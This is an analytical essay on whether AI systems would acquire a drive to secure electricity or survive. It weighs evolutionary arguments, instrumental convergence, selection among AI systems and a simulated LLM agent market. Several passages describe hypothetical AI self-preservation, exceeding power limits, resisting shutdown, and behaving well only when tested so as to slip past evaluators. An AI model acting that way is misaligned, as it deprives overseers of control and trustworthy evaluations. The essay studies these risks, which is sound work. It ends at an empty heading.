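For long-run evidence, they cite work by Lenton and colleagues on six energy revolutions, three in the history of life and three in human history, from early forms of photosynthesis to fire, farming and industry. They add a list of machines that starts with a man pushing a lever, at 0.05 horsepower, and ends with a nuclear power plant of 1970, at 1.5 million. These examples fit Lotka's expectation that total energy flow will rise when someone finds a way to tap an unused source. The examples are weaker evidence about individuals, because a list of the most powerful machine of each period leaves out all the small ones, such as the wristwatches made in countries with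 nuclear power stations. People also built the listed machines because they wanted power, so the list cannot show what would happen if nobody wanted it.

*Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action* treats reproductive success as too narrow a measure of fitness and prefers one based on the consumption of free energy. That would make the link between fitness and energy consumption true by definition. A forest fire would also seem to be fitter than the forest by this measure. The paper's examples include fish that went blind in dark caves and ground-dwelling birds whose wings shrank. Reproductive success explains these changes more easily, because an animal that no longer uses energy on useless eyes can use it to produce eggs. Evolving computer programs have lost code for similar reasons.

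### Living on almost nothing

Some of the most persistent organisms known use hardly any energy. Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, estimated how much power microbes use in the mud beneath the oceans. They modelled how fast organic matter decays there, worked out how much energy this releases and divided it by the estimated number of cells. The median was 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts per cell. A 20-watt lamp uses as much power as about 600 billion billion of these cells.

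Researchers had previously calculated that a cell in nature needs at least 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts to stay alive. Bradley and colleagues found that 84% of the cells get less than that. The figures come from a model, not measurements of single cells, but the share never fell below about 66% when Bradley and colleagues varied the main assumptions. Some of these microbes survive for thousands of years.

The microbes in the mud are a better example of lasting than of spreading. Bradley and colleagues think that division is unlikely to be widespread among cells with so little energy, and a population that doesn't reproduce can hardly evolve. These cells are therefore not evidence that selection is steadily producing thriftier microbes. They do show that the premise is wrong to treat outlasting and outgrowing as the same thing, since they outlast almost everything and barely grow.

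Dormancy has a clearer connection with selection. A dormant cell almost stops its activity and can resume it later. In the competition model, if *E* drops to 2 during a famine, A declines at a rate of 6 and B at a rate of 1, while a dormant type that needs only 0.01 hardly declines at all. If the famine is long enough, the dormant cells may be the only ones left to multiply when food returns. *Low Energy Subsurface Environments as Extraterrestrial Analogs* compares such cells to a seed bank and reports that in most environments the majority of microbes are short of energy and not dividing. Even a dormant cell has to repair its membrane and replace worn-out molecules, so it always needs some energy, but this doesn't mean that it always does better with more.

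### What selection favours

Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, so energy intake matters to the extent that it affects that number. The effect is often large, because growing, escaping and raising young all take energy. But getting energy can also reduce the number of descendants. Suppose each hour a bird spends gathering food feeds half a chick but adds 8 percentage points to the chance that a hawk kills the bird, and that its whole brood dies if it is killed. The expected number of surviving chicks is 2 × 0.68 = 1.36 for four hours a day, 3 × 0.52 = 1.56 for six, and 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 for eight. A bird that gathers for eight hours instead of six gets a third more food but leaves fewer descendants on average. Selection would favour birds that stop after about six hours, even when plenty of food remains.

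Studies of real animals are consistent with this kind of balance. Glazier cites research in which fitness within a species sometimes rises with the rate at which individuals use energy and sometimes falls with it. He considers the total rate at which a species turns energy into growth and offspring a useful index of its fitness, but a species can raise that total by having more members as well as by having members that each take in more energy. Hall and McWhirter have since complained that scientists who champion rival principles, a group in which they include Glazier, often argue against straw men. Their own view is close to Glazier's on this point, since they also tie useful power to survival and reproduction and accept that scarcity favours efficiency.

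The biology therefore supports the premise only under certain conditions. Selection favours taking in more energy when there is unused energy available and an organism can turn it into more offspring without losing too much in the process. The same conditions apply to AI, with copies in place of offspring.

Getting from there to a dominant drive would take still more, because even in animals, selection has not produced a drive for energy that usually overrides other aims. A hungry bird leaves its food when a hawk appears. Glazier notes that sexual selection can favour access to mates over access to energy. Like the stags he descends from, a red deer stag spends weeks of the autumn rut fighting rivals and guarding females, eats very little and loses a good deal of weight.

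## The objection that designed systems have no survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve. A red deer stag, by contrast, inherits both his appetite and his readiness to ignore it during the rut from ancestors that ate enough to breed. Russell disputed the article with his example of a robot that fetches coffee.

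### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which made survival and reproduction into instincts. Intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, as horns and claws did. Bigger horns help a ram win fights, but they don't make him want to fight. AI did not evolve this way, so they argue that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and people can apply its intelligence to whatever goal they choose.

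LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence.

The objection may be right about dominance, but a drive for energy is different. Even the gentlest elephant spends much of her day eating. A chess program is a better example of intelligence without any concern for survival, since it can beat every human player but does nothing when someone reaches for the plug. This shows that skill alone doesn't create a survival instinct. But the program plans only moves on a chessboard, so it can't take the plug into account, and it is a poor guide to how a machine would behave if its plans included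 its physical surroundings.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes him as saying in 2015 that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker develops the argument in his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection is a competition, but intelligence does not require those goals. If he is right, intelligence alone would not drive a machine to amass resources such as energy.

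Pinker adds that a superintelligent system could not build "the infrastructure that feeds it" unless people cooperated. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) says that people "spoon feed" machines their energy and that ChatGPT would last a few seconds without it. Both points concern what an AI could do for itself, and a system that can't secure its own power may still be driven to try.

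Pinker has also said that only a clueless engineer would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. A commenter on Richard Hanania's website replied with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine told to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, could use every supercomputer it can get to look for a counterexample, even though nobody gave it the goal of gaining power. Pinker's essay contains a partial answer. He thinks that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine brilliant enough to take over the world's computers would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted that. If he is right, the machine would be less likely to seize the power grid, but it could still ask for a bigger electricity allowance.

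### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the inference from evolution looks like this:

1. Natural selection gave animals their survival behaviour.
2. Natural selection did not shape AI.
3. So AI has no survival behaviour.

The fact that designed systems didn't evolve doesn't show that they have no survival instinct, just as it doesn't show that aeroplanes can't fly. The argument also requires the premise that only natural selection produces survival behaviour.

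In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) writes that he had long believed selfishness comes from natural selection, which he calls "the only way (or at least the most plausible one)" to produce it. Natural selection is not the only way to produce an energy drive, because Grey Walter wired recharging into his robot tortoises and the makers of robot vacuum cleaners write it into their software. The claim that it is the most plausible way is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that an energy drive is less likely without natural selection.

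How much the absence of natural selection lowers the risk depends on how likely the other causes are to produce a drive to secure energy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose natural selection would produce the drive with a probability of 90%, while reasoning from a goal, deliberate design and imitation of human text would each produce it with a probability of 10%, all independently. With all four at work, the chance of a drive is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 93%. Without selection, it falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which removes most of the risk. But if reasoning from a goal would produce the drive with a probability of 60% rather than 10%, the chance without selection is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9², or about 68%.

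So a critic who wants to show more than that the drive is less likely has to examine current AI systems and explain why the other causes wouldn't produce it either.

### Cells, rivers and language models

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) starts with why an organism needs anything at all. A living cell constantly produces its own parts, such as proteins and membranes, so it has to take in food and get rid of waste. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such a system autopoietic, or self-producing. It is also precarious, meaning that a lack of resources can easily interrupt this production, and if production stops, the organism dies.

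But needing a flow is not enough to create a drive. A river also depends on one, and Heylighen observes that it does nothing to refill itself in a drought, whereas a thirsty animal will walk a long way to a water hole. Natural selection produced this behavior by eliminating animals that stayed put. It also equipped the survivors with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer.

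A language model has none of this, according to Heylighen. It is allopoietic, meaning that it produces answers for people rather than its own chips or code. Its goals come from its users. A data centre draws electricity and gives off heat, but engineers designed the computation to be independent of both, and staff keep the power flowing. The energy flow "plays no role in the AI's decisions". If the electricity failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply.

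The objection is accurate for a chatbot. A power cut also does a chatbot little harm, because, unlike a starved cell, which decays, the numbers that make up the model stay on a disk, and the same model can run again when power returns.

A system's indifference to energy depends less on whether it is allopoietic than on whether information about energy reaches the part that makes decisions and whether acting on that information helps with the task. A robot vacuum cleaner is allopoietic, since it produces clean floors, but its battery level affects its decisions. Neither condition holds for a chatbot answering a question about Roman history, while both hold for an AI whose job is to make its own data centre cheaper to run. A self-improving AI that redesigned its hardware would have to work with power figures all the time.

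The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), draws on the same tradition as Heylighen. He thinks an AI could care about its survival only if it had a body that maintained itself, with parts that depended on one another and on the surroundings, and with no guarantee that any of it would last. Chatbots don't meet this condition, and neither do agents, which carry out multi-step plans, because a model's output has no effect on whether the model continues to exist.

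In the same essay, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Quanta Magazine concludes that Di Paolo's approach refutes him, because self-preservation would have to be the core goal, not a subgoal. The two men seem to be answering different questions, since Di Paolo's is about whether a system cares about surviving and Hinton's is about how it would behave.

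A machine with no survival instinct could still maintain its power supply as part of its job, just as a night porter can keep a hotel's generator running without caring about the hotel.

Di Paolo also describes what a machine that did care might be like. Its skills would fade without practice, and it could overheat while working, so it might ask to put off a job until the next day. It might spend much of its time saving energy.

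### Too many possibilities to plan

Heylighen has a separate argument against instrumental convergence, based on the frame problem. In AI research, this is the difficulty of deciding which of an action's countless possible consequences are worth considering. Chess offers about 30 moves at each turn, and he counts about 60 turns in a game, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

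Planning in the real world is even harder, because there is no fixed list of moves. Heylighen imagines a paperclip machine that tries to eliminate every possible obstacle. It would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and much else, and then the ways its remedies interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would create more risk of rust. No computer could finish this analysis, so he concludes that the scenario of convergent instrumental goals cannot happen.

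The chess figure counts against that conclusion, because chess programs beat the world's best players without examining 10⁸⁸ games. They look at a small number of promising lines, using the kind of shortcuts, known as heuristics, that Heylighen himself describes. The size of the search doesn't prevent a machine from playing chess well, so it shouldn't prevent one from noticing that its power is about to run out.

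A system needs very little planning ability to notice that it can't produce a result without power. It can also decide what to do about this from a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a backup battery costs 2% of what the task is worth. A system that can't tell whether the chance of a ruinous power cut is 5% or 20% should buy the battery either way, since both figures are above 2%.

The frame problem may even make a concern for energy more likely. A planner without enough computing capacity to think every situation through needs rules of thumb that work in many of them. "Make sure there's enough power" is an excellent one. People pack a phone charger for a trip without imagining all the calls they might need to make.

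Heylighen's argument counts against a machine that perfects its plan for the whole future, which several mathematical results on power-seeking assume, and against any attempt to remove every threat to the electricity supply. It doesn't rule out a machine that takes obvious precautions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. The same person will still stop to fill up the car if it is nearly out of petrol.

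Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem because they don't search all possible plans. Training on human text has taught them which next steps are plausible, so someone who asks for a design for a paperclip factory will not get a plan to use human flesh as raw material. The example is convincing, but the same training would not stop a model from planning for electricity. A sensible factory plan written by a person covers the power supply, and quite possibly a backup generator, but not seizing the national grid. If Heylighen is right, one would expect these models to give energy about as much attention as a competent factory manager does.

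### People who gather energy on the machine's behalf

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) also contrasts evolved minds with engineered ones. People are mortal, compete for mates and carry genes whose success depends on reproduction, and none of this is true of present AI systems. Leading language models also lack the fixed final goal that Estep thinks Omohundro and Bostrom took for granted. Millions of users bring their own goals to such a model, which contains them "as a river contains water". He knows of no clear mechanism by which it would develop instrumental goals on its own.

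Even so, as with the coffee robot, a temporary goal gives a machine a reason to stay on until the task is done.

Estep still sees reason for concern, but he attributes the drive to the people who control AI. Companies protect their models from attack and theft, improve them, and acquire chips, capital and energy for them. These are the instrumental goals on the classic list, except for keeping the machine's goals unchanged, and humans already pursue them for commercial reasons. His instrumental succession thesis is that as companies delegate more of this work, the tendencies will gradually pass to the AI, possibly completely. He compares the process to a car with two sets of controls. At first the human does all the driving while the automatic system learns, and eventually the human's steering wheel has no effect.

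On this view, an AI might come to manage its own energy supply without seizing it. It would not need a survival instinct at the start, so the objection from origins can be correct about today's models and still offer little reassurance about later ones.

Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it covers only programming, which is very different from handing over contracts with power stations. Even if a company let software buy its electricity, the software might only be carrying out the company's policy, without a motive of its own. One way to tell would be to cancel the policy. If the software looked for a way to keep buying instead of stopping, the drive would have become its own.

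Estep also doubts that a dominant AI would want ever more energy. Once it had no serious rivals, it might need only a modest defence, and he thinks people who expect it to expand endlessly are projecting biology onto machines. He treats his view as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to have ruled out the alternative.

### Training differs from design

Engineers building a language model choose the structure of the network, the training data and the measure of success. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in whatever direction improves the score. Nobody writes those numbers or can tell from them everything the model will do. When critics say that engineers design AI, they suggest that someone wrote down how it should behave, which was true of Walter's tortoises but isn't true of language models.

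The distinction between evolved and designed systems is less sharp than the objection requires. A writer interviewed in Executive Functions' *The God Test* calls the training of a language model "a lot like a process of natural selection". Heylighen partly agrees, describing training as a largely automated form of selection that makes successful responses more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

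Nate Soares, one of the two researchers behind the Bit Universe, draws a pessimistic lesson from the comparison. "You don't get what you train for," he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but after they invented Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. He thinks the helpfulness of today's AI may similarly fail to carry over when circumstances change.

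Heylighen answers that training resembles natural selection in its procedure, but rewards useful answers rather than survival and reproduction. Boudry compares AI to domesticated animals for a similar reason. Heylighen's answer is stronger for energy than for most things. The electricity a model receives during training doesn't depend on how good its answers are, so training has no occasion to reinforce an interest in electricity.

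By contrast, an agent trained on long tasks with a spending limit may learn to keep a reserve if running out of money always means failure. It may go on doing so when it no longer needs one, like the agent that kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The habit would probably apply to whatever was scarce in training, such as money or computing time, so electricity would matter only indirectly.

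Heylighen also says that training makes AI submissive, the opposite of selfish. He mentions chatbots that flatter their users so much that they have encouraged delusions and even suicide. These cases support his claim that training pushes AI toward submission, but they also support Soares, because they show that training can produce traits no developer wanted. So far, the flattery is evidence of an excessive drive to please, but not of a drive to survive.

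### Learning from people who want to live

In a debate on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker asked why anyone would want to emulate human intelligence in a machine. One answer is that human writing is by far the largest source from which a machine can learn to reason and converse. A machine trained on it acquires the writers' concerns along with their knowledge.

Heylighen finds it reassuring that language models imitate human writers. If a model has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong", because most writers would. But the same writers want to live, save for hard times and worry about blackouts. If a model has to continue a story in which an engineer reaches for a robot's plug, it can draw on many stories in which the robot resists. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans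 for murder or theft, but crime fiction contains such plans.

Heylighen could reply that a model acquires preferences only from text, and that these lack the force of an animal's needs. Estep similarly thinks that imitation of human self-preservation explains reports of models trying to avoid shutdown better than a new drive does. Both may well be right about the cause. But Mitchell, who also thinks the models are role-playing, warns that role play could have catastrophic effects if a system had access to someone's bank account. A model playing a survivalist could, for example, buy diesel with a company credit card.

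Human writing also describes many people who put something else before their own safety, and people who turn off the lights to save electricity. This is another reason not to expect an AI that imitates human writing to develop a dominant drive to survive or secure electricity.

Estep nevertheless suggests that imitation might lead to more lasting instrumental tendencies. He doesn't describe the steps, but they are not hard to imagine. An agent might first keep a reserve of computing time in imitation of careful people in its training texts. If the reserve helped it finish more tasks, further training would reinforce the habit, and the agent might then keep reserves regardless of the prompt.

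### Systems that do more than answer prompts

Heylighen describes a language model as active only while it processes an input. Between inputs it has no ongoing activity to disturb, and its parameters stay fixed after training. If a conversation disturbs it and someone then deletes the record, no trace of the disturbance remains.

The objection fits a chatbot better than it fits the agents that now work for hours on research tasks. These agents may keep notes, start other programs and draw on a budget. Suppose an agent has $50 to spend on computing and finds halfway through that the job will cost $60. To finish, it has to find a cheaper method or another $10, so the limit affects its decisions. Although it has no body and no fear of death, a shortage can make it fail at its task.

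A defender of the objection can reply that a person set the task and the budget, and that the sensible way to get $10 is to ask that person. This is a good answer when the task has an end and a supervisor is within reach. It is weaker when the job never finishes, as with the robot that keeps a café supplied.

A commenter at Human Progress offered a counterexample to the idea that intelligent machines must preserve themselves: a drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. Such a drone has no survival instinct, but it needs its battery until it reaches the target. If it planned well, it would avoid obstacles on the way and save no charge for a return flight. Its designers would not have to give it a wish to live for it to do this.

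Heylighen is confident about present models but makes one exception. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, and the variants that copied themselves best spread, the agents might evolve values of their own. Agents that needed electricity to make more copies might then compete with humans for it, so he advises against giving them the ability to replicate.

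## When natural selection would act on AI systems

Heylighen's exception for AI agents that copy themselves assumes that natural selection could act on software. It could, because selection doesn't require genes, cells or food. It acts on chain letters, for example. People change the wording as they pass the letters on, some versions persuade more readers to send copies, and after enough rounds those versions are nearly the only ones left.

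The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in whatever affects those rates.

### What to count as an individual

The unit to count is less obvious for AI than it usually is for rabbits, because sets of weights, agents, products and companies could all meet Lewontin's conditions.

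| Unit | How its members differ | What a successor inherits | How one outdoes another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training and fine-tuning | Some or all of the numbers | More people run or adapt it |
| Agent | Instructions, tools, memory | Text and code | Users start more copies of it |
| Product | Features and price | Designs that engineers reuse or rivals imitate | More customers |
| Company | Strategy and staff | Practices that other firms adopt | Faster growth, fewer failures |

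Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet all three conditions. He expects many different agents, since individuals, companies and armies will each want their own. He points out that heredity doesn't require exact copying. Engineers who train a new model from scratch still reuse the network designs and data that worked last time, so the new model resembles the old one.

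Differential fitness is harder to identify. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. A single AI service may consist of dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop. None of them runs long enough to compete for electricity, although engineers may reuse the parts that worked.

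Selection for energy intake is easiest to imagine among companies. A firm that secures a power supply early may outgrow one that waits years for a turbine, and other firms may then copy its methods. But those methods are purchasing practices, and both firms could be running identical AI models.

A widely copied model, such as a popular chatbot, will use a lot of electricity in total even if it has no tendency to seek it. Researchers would have to measure this tendency in each system and check whether it affects the number of copies to find out whether selection favours it.

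### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks's argument rests on the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to be selfish. For example, when a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother becomes ready to mate sooner, so he fathers more cubs of his own.

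In Hendrycks's scenario, companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do. At first people check the results carefully. After months without a mistake they check less, and they give the AI broader tasks and access to bank accounts. Some users set looser limits, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". An AI with looser limits has more options, so it generally gets better results, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks expects many of these systems to start protecting themselves, and some to become so involved in running power grids and financial systems that people can't easily switch them off.

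The same reasoning applies to electricity. Suppose one AI manages a data centre under the rule "never draw more power than the contract allows", and another may exceed the limit whenever the profit is larger than the fine. The second will earn more in any week when that happens, so companies that look only at earnings will copy it.

Speed makes this more worrying to Hendrycks. Evolution depends on the number of generations, and AI could pass through several in minutes.

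Extra options are an advantage only if the people copying the AI systems like the results and either don't notice the methods or don't mind them. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers is fairly reassuring. Chrome spread because it offered things users wanted, such as tabs and pop-up blockers, while Internet Explorer declined after it became known as slow and insecure. But he also notes that a product can spread by only appearing useful, and users can't always tell the difference.

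### How the share of energy-takers would change

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s gives a way to work out how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be the strength of the trait in each system and *w* the number of copies the system leaves. A bar means the average over the population. Then

change in mean trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a system and its copies, and E is the average of *w*Δ*z* over all systems. The first term describes selection, and the second describes changes during copying, such as mutation or retraining.

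Let *z* be 1 for a system that takes extra energy and 0 for one that doesn't, and suppose half the population takes it. If takers leave 1.2 copies each and the others leave 1.0, the average, *w̄*, is 1.1. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages, or 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045, so the share of takers rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. At the same rates, it would be 86% after ten generations.

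Developers could prevent this by making fewer copies of systems that run up high electricity bills. They could also retrain every copy so that it inherits only half of the tendency.

| Situation | Effect of selection | Effect of changes in copying | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takers leave 1.2 copies | +4.5 points | 0 | 54.5% |
| Developers penalise the cost, so takers leave 0.8 | −5.6 points | 0 | 44.4% |
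| Takers leave 1.2 copies, but retraining halves the trait | +4.5 points | −27.3 points | 27.3% |

(The figures are rounded.) Retraining would need to remove only a twelfth of the trait from each copy to cancel the takers' advantage in this generation. Animal breeders have no equivalent, since they can train a puppy but can't make it pass the training on to its offspring.

Hendrycks is right that Price's equation applies to AI, because it makes no reference to biology. But it applies equally when a farmer breeds calmer cattle. The equation can't show that AI will become selfish without values for reproductive success (*w*) and the change in a trait from parent to offspring (Δ*z*), which depend on who controls how AI systems are copied and corrected.

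People might lose control of one of these two quantities if AI systems improve themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case in which people decide how much computing each system's descendants get, but the AI systems design those descendants, so people control *w* but not Δ*z*. Suppose developers penalise takers as in the second row, but one in ten of the successors designed by the other systems turns out to be a taker. Selection lowers the takers' share by 5.6 percentage points, redesign raises it by the same amount, and it stays at 50%.

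Harris proved that fitness doesn't have to rise in such a model, since a line of AI systems could keep designing worse successors. Fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Under those conditions, developers who gave more computing to thriftier systems could expect a thriftier population in the long run. Harris acknowledges that the systems in his model can't communicate or adjust their designs in response to what people do, as real ones might.

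### Domesticated AI

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think very little can be inferred from this about what it will produce. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, copies are accurate but not perfect, and small changes accumulate. AI development departs from this pattern because companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once.

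Boudry and Friederich think the biggest difference between AI development and natural selection is that intelligent people direct AI development. They compare it to the domestication of animals. Human Progress explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Breeders have usually refused to breed from dogs that attack people, and they bred some rottweilers to be aggressive only because they wanted aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich expect AI companies to select for obedience in a similar way, because customers and regulators want it.

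This argument is strong for energy because the company that decides which AI to copy usually also pays for the electricity. It therefore has a reason not to copy an AI whose electricity costs more than the AI is worth.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a less reassuring view in PNAS. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two situations. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in ecosystem scenarios, even in very simple digital systems.

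They also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. But developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which people rely on to stay in control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that engineers have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. Chess programs never have to plan for their own power, though, whereas an AI that developers selected for managing a data centre's electricity well would be learning how to keep itself supplied.

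Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over how AI systems are selected. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. Even if the developer selected for docility, later users might select for addictiveness or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders. Nobody centrally planned medieval dog breeds either, and breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that every AI will become selfish. If criminals bred an AI to steal electricity, the harm would come from what the criminals wanted.

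Boudry's reply explains who is to blame, but it doesn't make the result much safer. A thief's guard dog is fully domesticated and can still bite the neighbours. Boudry's argument is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller and his co-authors describe it as moving closer to an ecosystem scenario, but people still chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring.

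### How breeding can go wrong

Breeders can lose a trait they wanted while selecting for something else. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with groups of 20 language-model agents that had to solve long arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one that received a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions.

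In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for every wrong answer. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they produced. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model works through a problem by writing tokens. A third group had no money, and the program removed two agents at random each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

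| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nobody had penalised it. The model gets more answers right when it writes out its working, so selecting against long answers also selected against correct ones. Some of the agents' surviving instructions included the phrase "silence is mandatory". The agents weren't scheming, because they didn't know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory.

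The random group, a useful control, improved without any selection, though not by a statistically significant amount. Perhaps it improved because the model that reworded the instructions tended to make them more careful. If so, selection in the token market may have had to work against that tendency. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and their agents never interacted with each other, so a real market might behave differently.

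Producing tokens takes electricity, so the token market is also a small test of what happens when systems pay for something close to energy. Its agents came to use fewer tokens, but their work got worse as a result. In the last round, the average agent used 160 tokens and earned only 100 units, so it was still losing money and under pressure to cut further. This is evidence against the idea that competition always favours higher consumption. But if developers selected only for accuracy, and longer calculations gave more accurate answers, they might end up with systems that used more energy, although nobody had asked for that. Token use did rise in the market with fines, but not significantly more than in the random group.

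Breeders are also limited to selecting on what they can see. In *Reply to Boudry*, their July response to a letter in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call this "phenotypic" evaluation, because people judge a complex AI by its behaviour without fully understanding how it works. Such testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet the system would fail about 100 times a day if it were used a million times a day.

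Boudry replies in his essay *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a dog doesn't know when the breeder is judging it, and an AI that could tell when people were testing it would present a different problem. Suppose there are 100 systems. Fifty take no extra energy, 40 take it in ways that tests reveal, and ten take it only when nobody is testing. In each generation, developers allow the systems that tests catch only 0.8 copies each on average, while those that take energy only when untested leave 1.2 and those that take none leave 1.0.

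| Generation | Takers that tests reveal | Takers that tests miss | All takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 4% | 53% | 57% |

By the tenth generation the developers would believe that they had nearly solved the problem, although there would be more takers than at the start. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the general rule that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The table assumes that hidden takers exist at the start and that tests never improve. Better tests or retraining every copy could change the result completely.

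Harris reached a related conclusion mathematically. If an AI gets extra copies by deceiving human judges, on top of those it gets through real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception. He suggests that developers could reduce the risk by basing reproduction on objective measures instead of human opinion. That would help against flattery. But the token count in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was objective, and selection on it still ruined the agents' arithmetic, so an objective measure also has to cover enough of what people care about.

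Boudry doubts that today's models deceive anyone in the evolutionary sense. A moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes is more likely to survive and breed because of the deception. He argues that a language model gains no comparable advantage, since how well it deceives doesn't affect whether it is copied. He adds that companies train against deceptive behaviour when they discover it, so deception probably makes a model less likely to be copied. This is reasonable for deception that people discover, but it is harder to apply to a model whose false confidence wins it more customers, because the developer may well base its next model on that one.

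Competition among developers could favour or discourage AIs that use more electricity. Suppose extra electricity makes an AI's work worth $10 more to each customer. If it costs the developer $4 per customer, rivals that refuse to use it will lose business, but if it costs $15, developers that use it will lose money. If someone else pays, such as the customer or city residents through higher bills, competition favours the extra use whatever the price. Domestication therefore protects best when the people who choose the AI also pay for the electricity it uses.

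Müller and his co-authors worry that markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who thinks competition has instead pushed companies to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Newer models do better on alignment tests, which is what domestication should produce. But those tests measure visible behaviour, so good scores can't rule out failures the tests miss.

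### AI that copies itself without permission

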